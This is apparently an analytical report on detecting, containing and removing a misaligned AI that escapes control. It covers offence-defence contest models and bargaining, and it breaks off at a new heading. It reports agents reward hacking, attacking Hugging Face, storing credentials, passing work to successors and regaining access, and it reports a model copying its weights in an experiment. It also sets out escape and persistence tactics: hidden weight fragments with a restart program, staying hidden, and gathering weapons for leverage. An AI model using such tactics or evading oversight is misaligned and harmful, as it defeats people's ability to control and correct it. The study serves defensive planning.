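At Hugging Face, the agents were looking for answers to a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do and being fairly cautious. OpenAI similarly attributes the attack to reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

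Evidence from other tests is mixed. According to Palisade's paper, success on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. The paper also describes a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to obey harmful requests, then gave it a chance to copy its weights out of the company. The model did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. The situation was artificial, and METR gives such demonstrations little weight, but the experiment suggests that a model may try to escape when it has a reason to.

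Agents can also become hard to stop even if survival isn't one of their goals. OpenAI had trained its research model to persist with difficult tasks and to work with other agents, which are both useful in a commercial product. The longer an agent worked on an ExploitGym task, the more likely it was to join the message board. Some agents then created accounts, stored credentials and passed work to successors because this helped them with the test. A misaligned AI that did aim to survive would have reason to do the same.

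In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than a factor of 100. This is encouraging for AIs that companies run themselves, but a misaligned AI running on stolen computers could discard such instructions.

One of the outside investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one. The July agents used the storage service so heavily that it stopped working on July 4, which led OpenAI to investigate and take it offline the next day. Agents trying to survive might give less warning, since they would have good reason to stay hidden by using such a service less.

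## Can it be found and removed?

To remove a misaligned AI, defenders have to detect it, work out what it is and where it came from, shut down every running copy, and confirm that nothing left could restart it. AI companies are already building emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

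*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to an escaped AI into containment, which stops it from operating freely, and neutralisation, which eliminates the threat. If people lift containment before neutralising the AI, they face roughly the same threat as before.

### Finding it among ordinary customers

A cloud company can see which of its machines are busy and which account is renting them. A network operator can see which machines exchange data, although encryption usually hides the content. A payment company can see who pays whom. A misaligned AI posing as an ordinary start-up might look normal in any one of these records.

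Suppose the incumbents rent out 100 million machines and a misaligned AI runs on 1,000 of them. An automated check catches 99 per cent of the AI's machines and wrongly flags one ordinary machine in a thousand. It flags 990 of the AI's machines and about 100,000 ordinary ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is correct. Now suppose payment records allow a second check that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. The machines flagged by both checks include about 980 of the AI's and about 100 ordinary ones, so about nine in ten of these alarms are correct.

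Separate companies now hold most of these records and can't freely combine them. Incumbents that ran cloud services, networks and payments could combine them, but this would help less if the checks tended to make the same mistakes, for example because both flagged any firm with a secretive owner. The incumbents would also know much less about computers in homes and offices, where they might see only the network traffic.

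### Who is attacking?

Once defenders notice an attack, they need to know who is behind it. RAND's 2025 exercise, Robot Insurgency, shows why. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs in which a total of 50 participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

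In the first part of the scenario, a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories, and nobody knew what their goals were.

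The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response. The players therefore also looked for measures that would be useful regardless of who the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

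Even after the players knew they were facing an AI, they weren't sure how to attack it. Smith and colleagues report that players in every run wanted to shut down only the riskiest robots and control systems, but didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could do it. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate a response.

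Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but this is weak evidence about real AIs, because the scenario's premise was that the AI had already spread worldwide within a week. The exercise is better evidence of how people make decisions when they don't know who is attacking. Incumbents that owned the cloud services would know more, since they could trace the accounts behind an attack and compare any weights they found with those of known models. However, if the incumbents were rival countries, each would have to trust the others' records, and a misaligned AI could gain time by making its attack look like a rival's.

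### Shutting it down everywhere

An AI operating globally depends on data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, and Gruetzemacher proposes containing it by cutting these off. Defenders would start with measures that do little damage, such as isolating a single data centre. If those failed, they would shut down cloud regions and parts of the network. They would cut electricity and production only as a last resort, because billions of people could lose medical care, food and water.

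The cheap measures work best soon after an escape, while the AI still depends on a few identifiable computers. They also work only if the AI needs infrastructure the authorities can reach, but Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated AI may have spread to consumer devices that are hard to target.

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, starts from that much worse situation, in which the AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. He looks for responses that the United States could carry out alone, quickly and with global effect. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his conclusions don't apply to them.

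One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear weapon in space. The pulse induces high voltages in electronics on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, it can induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which may be enough to destroy small components connected to the antenna. But a metal-sided building without windows reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be well shielded too. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

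The pulses might knock out power grids even if they left the computers intact. People would then lose the electricity and communications they need to fight the AI, while the AI might recover from backups or carry on with shielded robots. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable. If defenders know which data centres the AI is using, cutting power to those centres would do far less harm.

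Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI can't spread or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

- The large companies that run the internet's backbone could stop announcing routes to their networks, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. Washington would need control of most of these companies at once, and many are foreign. A capable AI might also set up routes through smaller networks.
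- The operators of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, could switch off its 13 root servers. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired, but an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- People could physically disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still work.

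Shutting down the internet would also disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and military operations. Vermeer considers the domain name system the most practical target and physical disconnection probably infeasible. None of the three methods would destroy the AI, and people would have to organise its destruction without the internet.

The last option is to send specialised AI after the misaligned one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing time on useless calculations, leaving less for the misaligned AI. They would have to adapt faster than the misaligned AI could delete them. A built-in off switch would let people get rid of them afterwards, but the misaligned AI might find and use it first.

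A "hunter/killer" AI would instead search for copies of the misaligned AI and delete them. It would have to be capable enough to beat its target yet stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict. Its major advantage is that it could run in large data centres, while its target would have to gather computing power from scattered machines. He thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built or tested either kind for this purpose. The vermin would slow down every machine they occupied, and people could lose control of either program.

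### What changes if aligned AIs run the infrastructure

The online essay *Environments for killing AIs* argues that killing a rogue AI may be impossible in today's environment, but that people can change the environment. It imagines other AIs joining forces against one that breaks an agreement. Aligned AIs that already ran key infrastructure would create such an environment and remove several of the obstacles Vermeer describes.

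| Measure | What becomes easier | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | The incumbents can switch off their own data centres, so they have less need for a pulse | A pulse would damage their own equipment and could start a nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | They already control most of the backbone and the name servers | Private links and satellites may still work, and the incumbents need the network too |
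| Digital vermin | They can fill or reserve their own machines without breaking in | They may have no access to, or legal right to enter, other people's devices |
| Hunter/killer AI | They have administrator access, plenty of computing power and AIs that people can trust | The hunters have to stay aligned while fighting a hostile AI |

Vermeer doubts that people could make a hunter/killer AI that was both powerful and controllable. The biggest change in this scenario is that the incumbents would have such AIs by assumption, and could also find and shut down copies on their own machines without anything as drastic as a global internet shutdown.

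But the more the incumbents rely on AI to run factories and hospitals, the more harm they would do by turning off networks or data centres. Their leaders may therefore hesitate while the misaligned AI spreads. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity, partly because leaders who expect manageable damage are more likely to order a shutdown in time. He also recommends automatic cut-offs that disconnect a system if the cut-off itself stops working, so that an AI can't protect itself by sabotaging them.

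### Stored copies as a route back

An AI can be restarted from stored weights even after every running copy has stopped. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that splits its weights into pieces, hides them on many people's devices, and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that people are relaxing their containment measures, the program uses the pieces to restart the AI and gives it a prompt prepared in advance. The restarted AI might be extremely slow, but it would know what went wrong the first time.

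Defenders may find the AI and still fail to remove it, because removal requires finding every copy. Suppose there are 300 stored copies and defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They will almost certainly find at least one, but they have only a 5 per cent chance of finding all 300. On average they will miss three, and they won't know whether any remain.

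Cloud owners could search their own storage and compare files with the AI's known weights, though encryption would defeat a simple comparison. A misaligned AI made by slightly retraining an open-weight model could be even harder to remove, because the changes can often be saved in a file much smaller than the model. The AI would need to hide only that file, since anyone restarting it could download the original model.

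According to Gruetzemacher, leaving some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely would keep the AI from returning. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that it was gone. He thinks people are unlikely to do this unless the incident came close to threatening humanity's survival.

### Why Conficker lasted

Ordinary malware gives some evidence of how long unwanted software survives. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 new internet domains for instructions. Defenders had to block all of them, because the attackers needed to register only one.

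Microsoft, other security firms and the organisations that register domains formed a working group, which from early 2009 mostly managed to block the domains the worm could use to get updates. The group made small errors on two occasions that March, and the attackers used them to update some of the infected machines. The new version generated a list of 50,000 possible domains a day, which gave defenders far more to block, and it could also pass updates directly from one machine to another. Still, the group largely cut off the attackers, who eventually abandoned the worm.

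Cleaning the computers took much longer. Well over six million still had the worm about a year later, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*, and more than five million did in early 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) put the number at nearly a million in 2014. The internet-records company DomainTools still reported over 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared. These counts aren't strictly comparable, because the same computer can appear under many addresses.

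In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage. For the median country, Asghari and colleagues estimate that the number of infected machines after t weeks was

N(t) = N(0) × e^(−0.009t)

which is a fall of about 37 per cent a year. Starting from six million, the formula gives about one million after three years and nine months, close to the number they found. At that rate, it would take about 33 years to get down to a single machine.

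Conficker survived largely because nobody made removing it a priority. Microsoft had released a fix before researchers first detected the worm, but a third of computers still lacked it in January 2009. The worm also disabled Windows updates and antivirus programs, and the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, noted that some organisations had cleaned machines that became infected again after a restart. Germany, Japan and several other countries set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. They suggest that some internet providers may have thought a disabled worm was too small a threat to justify the cost of contacting customers.

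Incumbents would have more reason to remove every copy if they knew that a single one left behind could restart a misaligned AI. They could also send fixes to every device they managed. But the worm's history shows how easily people lose interest once the immediate danger has passed, and old machines that nobody updates could still hold copies.

### Where the comparison with malware fails

Conficker could run unnoticed on an ordinary home computer for years because it needed very little computing power. A capable AI keeps expensive chips busy, uses a noticeable amount of electricity and slows down the machine's other work. Far fewer machines can run one at a useful speed, and many of those are in data centres that the aligned AIs would control. This makes a running AI much easier to remove than Conficker. But an AI could look for new weaknesses and respond to the clean-up, while Conficker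 could change only when its owners updated it.

The comparison works better for stored copies, which need only disk space. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, the open-weight model that agents copied in Palisade's trials, take up about 119 gigabytes. Suppose an AI of that size divides its weights into 1,000 pieces of about 119 megabytes and stores each piece on 1,000 devices, using a million devices in all. If 37 per cent of the remaining devices drop out each year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one copy of every piece survives ten years is still above 90 per cent. After 15 years, each piece has about one copy left on average, but several hundred pieces have none, so nobody can recover the complete weights. A small program could keep the weights recoverable for longer by making new copies as devices disappear, but defenders might notice it.

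Another malware case resembles Vermeer's digital vermin. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, took over internet-connected cameras and routers by trying common factory passwords, and its operators used them to flood websites with traffic. Later that year, researchers discovered Hajime, a worm that broke into the same kinds of device and then blocked some of Mirai's ways in. Hajime displayed a message whose writer claimed to be a well-meaning hacker securing the devices.

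Hajime shows that one program can keep another off a device without the owner's help. But Hajime and its rival Mirai both ran only in the device's memory, so a restart erased them and left the device open to whichever arrived next. Hajime's author had to keep reinfecting devices to protect them, whereas incumbents could permanently fix any devices they managed. Hajime also couldn't stop people from making new versions of Mirai, because Mirai's author had published the source code. The incumbents would face the same problem if someone published a misaligned AI's weights.

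### When removal works but new ones keep escaping

Even if defenders remove every misaligned AI, new ones may keep appearing. If 12 escape each year and each lasts a month, an average of one is at large at any time.

A series of AIs that are each removed within a month is much less dangerous than one AI that survives all year. If an AI starts with 200 chips and doubles its holdings every month, it has 400 when defenders remove it at the end of the first month. Left alone for a year, it would have more than 800,000. Regular removal therefore prevents misaligned AIs from displacing the aligned ones, as long as each newcomer has to start from scratch. It works less well if newcomers can use what earlier ones left behind, as agents at OpenAI did in July 2026 when they used an old key and code to regain access. AIs from different developers might have incompatible aims, but one could still use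 passwords that another had stolen.

The average also doesn't show how long the hardest cases last. Suppose defenders remove 11 of the year's 12 escaped AIs within a day, but the twelfth lasts a full year. The average number at large is still about one, but that one AI has a year to grow and hide copies of itself. To prevent this, defenders should concentrate on the AIs that are hardest to find, even if that does little to speed up the typical removal.

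The slowest step also matters most. If an AI is typically at large for 30 days, with 25 days before anyone detects it, two to identify it and three to shut it down, halving the detection time saves 12 and a half days. Better kill switches that halved the shutdown time would save only a day and a half, and would do little about an AI that nobody had found.

Small risks add up here too. If each escaped AI has a 1 per cent chance of leaving behind a stored copy that defenders never find, and 120 AIs escape over ten years, the chance that at least one leaves such a copy is about 70 per cent.

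## Can a weaker attacker beat a richer defender?

A misaligned AI that expects defenders to find and remove it may attack early, even with poor odds, because it has little to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes this point and adds that an AI might also attack because it overestimates its chances. Defenders therefore have to expect attacks from far weaker opponents. How well they can withstand these attacks depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack.

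### The case for the attacker

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that even powerful good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Destroying things is easier than protecting them. People may not trust a good AI enough to give it the authority and resources it needs for defence. A bad AI can also ignore the law and doesn't have to get different groups of people to agree.

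Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The options he considers feasible are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on friendly AIs that don't accept human correction, or build an enormous defence system after an AI has already caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these.

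Another post in his series on AGI lists things a bad AI could do that a good one wouldn't, such as stealing resources, lying to institutions, and causing wars, pandemics and blackouts. A commenter, Max Ra, questioned whether these give bad AIs an advantage overall, because he expected people to be very hostile to any AI they hadn't verified or had caught lying and stealing. This objection is stronger if aligned AIs run most of the infrastructure, since an unverified AI would have to get past them to rent a server or open an account.

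Even a very destructive attack might not let a weak AI take over. If the AI holds 1 per cent of all resources and destroys 90 per cent of the incumbents' resources without losing any of its own, it ends up with about 9 per cent of what is left. To match the incumbents, it would have to destroy about 99 per cent of their resources, and by then it would probably have wrecked the power stations and chip factories that it also needs. A pandemic could kill people and leave the machines intact, but the aligned AIs would still be running those machines. The ease of destruction is therefore more reason to fear terrible harm than to expect a takeover.

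Lack of trust could do more to reduce the incumbents' lead. If people let their AIs use only a tenth of their resources for defence, a lead of 99 to 1 falls to about 10 to 1, and if they allow only a hundredth, the two sides are roughly even. Incumbents whose AIs already run the security forces have presumably overcome most of this distrust, but people may still be slow to approve a particular action. OpenAI's staff, for example, let their agents' test continue in June 2026 even after finding the message board.

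### What a lead of 99 to 1 is worth

Economists describe conflicts like this with a contest success function, a formula that converts what each side commits into how well it does. In the standard version, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, a misaligned AI that commits x against incumbents who commit y gets

share = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The share can be either the AI's chance of winning everything or its portion of a divisible prize. The exponent m measures how much a lead counts.

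| m | AI's share with 1 against 99 | AI's share with 10 against 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 25% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.2% |

A 1 per cent "share" can mean either a 1 per cent chance that the attacker wins everything and displaces the incumbents, or a division of the prize in which the attacker gets 1 per cent and the incumbents keep the rest.

If the two sides fight over all the resources every year, and each commits everything it has, they coexist over many rounds when m is 1 or less, and the larger one in effect eliminates the smaller when m is more than 1. This is because each fight raises the ratio of their holdings to the power m. Suppose the AI starts with 1 per cent of the resources. With m at 0.5, its share rises to 9 per cent, then 24, then 36, and eventually approaches half. With m at 1, it stays at 1 per cent. With m at 2, it falls to about one part in 100 million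 after two fights.

Nobody has measured m for a conflict between AIs, and it probably varies with the kind of fighting. A large lead might be decisive in a battle between robot armies but matter much less in a search for secret ways into a computer network.

### Refuges and surrender

Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides' efforts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares it with a formula that depends on the difference:

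share = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k plays a similar role to m. With k at 0.04, an AI that commits 1 unit against 99 has about a 2 per cent chance of winning. If both sides double their efforts, to 2 and 198, its chance drops to 0.04 per cent, whereas Tullock's formula gives the same result in both cases. A newcomer that grows only as fast as the incumbents could therefore keep its share of resources but become much less likely to win a fight.

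Under the difference formula, an AI that commits nothing against 99 units still gets 1.9 per cent. Hirshleifer considers this realistic, because even an unopposed victor needs effort to find and collect the spoils. He thinks the difference formula suits conflicts with hiding places, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted, while the ratio formula suits an open battlefield where both sides know everything. A misaligned AI scattered over other people's computers is closer to the first situation, so it could lose every battle and still leave a remnant that nobody bothers to hunt down.

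Which formula applies also affects whether rivals can live in peace. In Hirshleifer's analysis, each side chooses its effort given what the other side is doing. With the ratio formula, peace can't last, because if neither side commits anything and they split the prize, either can take all of it by committing the smallest possible amount. With the difference formula, a tiny effort brings only a tiny gain, so both sides may prefer not to fight. In one of his examples, with k at 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, neither side commits anything and each gets half.

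One side may also give up. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first commits about 66 units, and the second commits nothing and keeps 6.7 per cent. This minority share results from the difference in how much the two sides value the prize, since Hirshleifer assumes that their efforts are equally effective. An AI whose existence is at stake might value the prize more than the incumbents do, and so have less reason to give up.

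### A hundred ways in

A weak attacker gets more chances if it can attack in many places. With a 1 per cent chance of success on each of 100 independent fronts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

This can still hold when the AI has to divide its forces. If both sides spread their resources evenly over the 100 fronts, the ratio on each front is still 1 to 99, so with m at 1 the AI has a 1 per cent chance on each. But with m at 2, its chance on each front is only 0.01 per cent, and its chance of at least one success is about 1 per cent.

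According to the "single domain theorem" in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an attacker that wins any one domain sufficient for takeover defeats the whole defence. This is nearly true by definition, so the important question is whether any such domain exists. The paper suggests that an incredibly deadly bioweapon might be one, but admits that the threshold is unclear. Most successes fall far short of that threshold. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face succeeded in one domain, and OpenAI still shut them down.

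Incumbents can also put several defences on each front. If an attack has to get through three independent layers and each stops nine attacks in ten, it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If the attacker tries once on each of 100 such fronts, the chance of at least one success is under 10 per cent.

The 63 per cent figure also assumes the AI can keep attacking after each failure. If it attacks one front at a time, and each failure gives defenders an even chance of finding and removing it, its overall chance of success falls to about 2 per cent. It could avoid this by attacking every front at once, but then it would have to prepare a hundred attacks without anyone noticing.

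### When both sides invest more

Shulman expects aligned AI to make its owners enormously rich, so it matters how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides can spend more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this with simple models of invasions and cyberattacks. In both, as the two sides invest more, the attacker gains an advantage at first and the defender gains one later.

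In the invasion model, a defender has to guard every point on a border, while the attacker can choose where to strike. Each point has room for only a limited force, and the attacker needs a local advantage to break through. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, there are ten points, each with room for one unit of force, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage. If each side has one unit, the defender has to spread it across all ten points, so the attacker can send its whole unit against a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 of a unit gets through after losses. With two units each, 1.2 units get through. With five each, none do, because the defender can put half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop a full-strength attack.

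France's Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications on its eastern border, didn't cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited this gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

In the same model, a lead of 99 to 1 isn't enough if the defender spreads its forces evenly over more than 198 points. A small attacker that sends everything to one point then has the 2-to-1 advantage it needs there. The incumbents would have to become rich enough to defend every point adequately, or move their forces quickly. The model doesn't allow for reinforcements, but incumbents who control the networks could send software and computing power to a threatened site in seconds, though they couldn't move troops or robots that fast.

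In the cyber model, the two sides search for zero days, which are software flaws that the defender doesn't know about. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, all at random, then the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. Once the defender has found all N, the attacker has none. With 1,000 flaws and incumbents who always find 99 times as many as the misaligned AI, the numbers are:

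| Flaws the AI finds | Flaws the incumbents find | Flaws only the AI knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 495 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 891 | 1.0 |
| 11 | All 1,000 | 0 |

When both sides invest more, the AI's stock of secret flaws at first nearly triples, even though the incumbents keep their 99-fold lead. Two or three flaws may be enough to do serious damage. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero days in Windows.

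The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because attackers rarely find the same ones. The model's results fit his argument at the top of the table, where the incumbents' 99 discoveries barely reduce the AI's chance of having a secret flaw, but contradict it at the bottom, where those discoveries leave no flaws for the AI to find.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's cyber model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. New software helps the attacker because it brings new flaws. To reach the bottom of the table and stay there, the incumbents have to find flaws faster than their own programmers and AIs create them.

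A defender can expect this eventual advantage if a full-strength defence at any point is enough to stop an attack there, and if the defender can mount such a defence everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship can ever meet the second condition against missiles, because interceptors fired in very large numbers would get in one another's way. They are far from certain, but they think defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, might fill the space around a target.

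### Flaws, missiles and pathogens

These models give a way to test Shulman's claim that rich defenders could withstand cyber, nuclear and biological attacks.

On software, he argues that a defender with vast wealth would very probably find any zero day that an attacker with tiny wealth could find, and could also pay for extremely secure systems. This holds at the bottom of the table above but not in the middle, so it depends on how thoroughly the incumbents search as well as on how much richer they are. They also have to get their fixes installed. Conficker spread to millions of computers even though Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

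On nuclear weapons, Shulman imagines millions of drones, interceptors and other defences for every attempted attack. A simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe cite gives the expected number of missiles that hit as

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits. Take P as one half and Q as 1. With 100 missiles and ten interceptors for each, the attacker can expect about 0.1 hits. If both sides have ten times as many, it can expect one. Growth at a constant ratio therefore helps the attacker, but a better ratio helps the defender far more. With 20 interceptors for each of the original 100 missiles, the expected number of hits is about 0.0001.

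The interceptors have to be in the right place, though. If the incumbents spread 99,000 interceptors evenly over 1,000 cities, each city has 99. An attacker with 1,000 missiles can fire them all at one city, and if each interceptor can stop only one missile, at least 901 will get through. With Shulman's million interceptors for every missile, each city would have a million interceptors, or 1,000 for each missile fired at it. That would be enough, but it requires a lead in weapons of a million to one rather than a hundred to one. Even then, a decoy that fooled every interceptor in the same way could defeat them all, and so could the crowding that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. Shulman adds that people could move far away in space and back up their minds, which would need technology that doesn't exist yet.

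He proposes defending against biological weapons with physical barriers, detection and sterilisation. With barriers and sterilisation, defenders don't have to predict which pathogen an attacker will make. But these defences have to protect people wherever they live and work, and a contagious disease can spread from one unprotected place to many others. People would also have to accept the inconvenience and expense before an attack, when the measures might seem unnecessary.

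Shulman's argument is mainly about what a very rich civilisation could build, while Byrnes's is about what people would let their AIs do. Both could be right at different times. Incumbents who had just gained control of the world's infrastructure might have a huge lead but still be very vulnerable to a pathogen because they hadn't yet built the barriers.

Shulman also considers weapons that no amount of wealth could defend against, such as vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the physics of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. He expects a vast civilisation to discover such a weapon before any small rival, and then to ban it safely, by force if it couldn't negotiate a treaty. For weapons of that kind, he too relies on preventing an attack.

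*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (July 2025) rates the balance in six areas and is less optimistic than Shulman about the present.

| Area | Balance in 2025 | What could decide it later |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Whether detection can keep up with the creation of new pathogens |
| Cyber | Moderately favours attack | Whether proofs that software is secure can cover large systems, and how quickly defenders adopt them |
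| Persuading the public | Unclear, may favour attack | Whether true information tends to win |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Whether AI advisers can reliably spot manipulation |
| Physical security | Depends on the situation | How quickly defenders can detect, respond and buy equipment |
| Control of economic sectors | Uncertain | How much an AI can earn illegally, and how little it needs |

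The analysis calls these estimates speculative, and they don't assume that aligned AIs already control key infrastructure. The estimate in the last row is uncertain partly because law-abiding AIs could take over the profitable work that is legal but would leave theft to a misaligned AI.

### Defenders who have to obey the law

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an aligned AI can't break the law as a misaligned one can, because it answers to people or companies who are legally responsible for what it does. What it may do would depend on whom it works for:

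- A security company's AI could protect its clients' systems but might have few legal options beyond them.
- A police AI would have wider powers, but only within its own country and only after somebody had broken the law.
- An army's AI could act abroad, at the risk of starting or widening a war.
- A secret service's AI could act covertly, with a similar risk if another country discovered it.
- An AI that had taken over the functions of a state could do whatever the constitution allowed.

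The police AI is clearly weak against an AI that can gain power by lawful means, such as persuasion. A defender also can't simply ask an AI's owner to turn it off, because the owner may approve of what it is doing or not see it as a threat. Legislators could relax the rules for defensive AI, but according to the analysis, looser rules could themselves threaten citizens and might be hard to pass if the public didn't understand the danger.

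The law also helps defenders. They can raise money openly, hire staff, use ordinary communications and call on the authorities, while a misaligned AI that does the same risks exposing itself. Incumbents that own the infrastructure can do a great deal legally, since a company can search its own data centres and switch off its own machines. Legal limits would hinder them mostly on private computers and in countries they don't govern.

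Under the contest formula, legal limits on the incumbents would have to be very severe to cancel a large lead. With m at 1, limits that made the incumbents' resources half as effective would raise the AI's share from 1 to 2 per cent. The sides would be equal only if the law made each unit of the incumbents' resources 99 times less effective than the AI's. That is hard to imagine for defence as a whole but possible on a particular front, for example if the AI were hiding in a country that refused to let the incumbents in.

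### Who gets the best hacking tools first?

Scholars have debated for decades whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars seem to lean towards the view that attackers do. Recent experiments with self-copying agents don't settle the question, because nobody was defending the target machines.

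UK AISI estimates that defenders have a head start of roughly half a year over anyone who relies on open-weight models. AI companies can help defenders use that time by giving them early access to new models, as OpenAI does through its Daybreak programme.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's point about similar tools suggests why early access could be valuable. If a new model can find 800 of a system's 1,000 flaws, and tends to find the same 800 whoever runs it, defenders who get it first can fix those 800 before an attacker has a comparable model. If each user instead found an unrelated set of 800, an attacker who later used the model could expect to find 160 flaws that the defenders had missed.

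The head start helps much less if fixes take many months to reach the machines that need them. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

It also gives no protection against a misaligned AI that starts out as one of the incumbents' own best models. Hugging Face could not test its defences in advance against the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the July attack.

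## Could a misaligned AI bargain for its survival?

An AI that can't defeat the incumbents might still get them to leave it alone. Fighting usually destroys things both sides want, so there should be some settlement both would prefer. The political scientist James Fearon built a model around this idea in 1995 to explain why countries go to war anyway. The model applies to any two parties that can hurt each other.

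### What each side would accept

Suppose a fight would decide who gets all the resources, and the misaligned AI would win with probability p, the kind of number that the contest formula tries to supply. Fighting costs the AI c1 and the incumbents c2, both as shares of the total. If it fights, the AI can expect p − c1, so it should accept any settlement that gives it more than that. The incumbents can expect 1 − p − c2, so they should be willing to give up anything less than p + c2. Both sides prefer a settlement to a fight whenever the AI's share x satisfies

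p − c1 < x < p + c2

If p is 2 per cent, c1 is 1 per cent and c2 is 10 per cent, the AI's share can be anywhere from 1 to 12 per cent. The model doesn't determine where in that range the AI and the incumbents would settle. If the incumbents could make a single final offer, they would give the AI barely more than 1 per cent.

The top of the range depends much more on the damage the AI can do than on its chance of winning. Doubling its chance of winning raises the top from 12 to 14 per cent, while doubling the damage raises it to 22 per cent. Even an AI that was certain to lose could in principle get up to 10 per cent. An AI that wants a deal therefore has more reason to collect weapons that would hurt the incumbents than to build an army that might defeat them.

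### When removal is cheap

If the incumbents can simply switch the AI off, they have no reason to negotiate. With p at 0.01 per cent and c2 at 0.1 per cent, they would give up at most about a tenth of a per cent, and they might lose more than that by negotiating.

But c2 covers everything the incumbents would lose by attacking, including any harm they do to themselves. If they could reach the AI only by shutting down the internet, c2 would include the losses from the shutdown. An AI that had spread over millions of private devices could therefore have bargaining power without threatening anyone, because the incumbents would lose so much by removing it.

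To use this bargaining power, a misaligned AI would have to reveal that it exists. Incumbents who hadn't been looking for it would start, and might find it easier to remove than either side expected. A well-hidden AI would probably do better to say nothing unless it expected incumbents to find it soon.

### Agreeing on who is stronger

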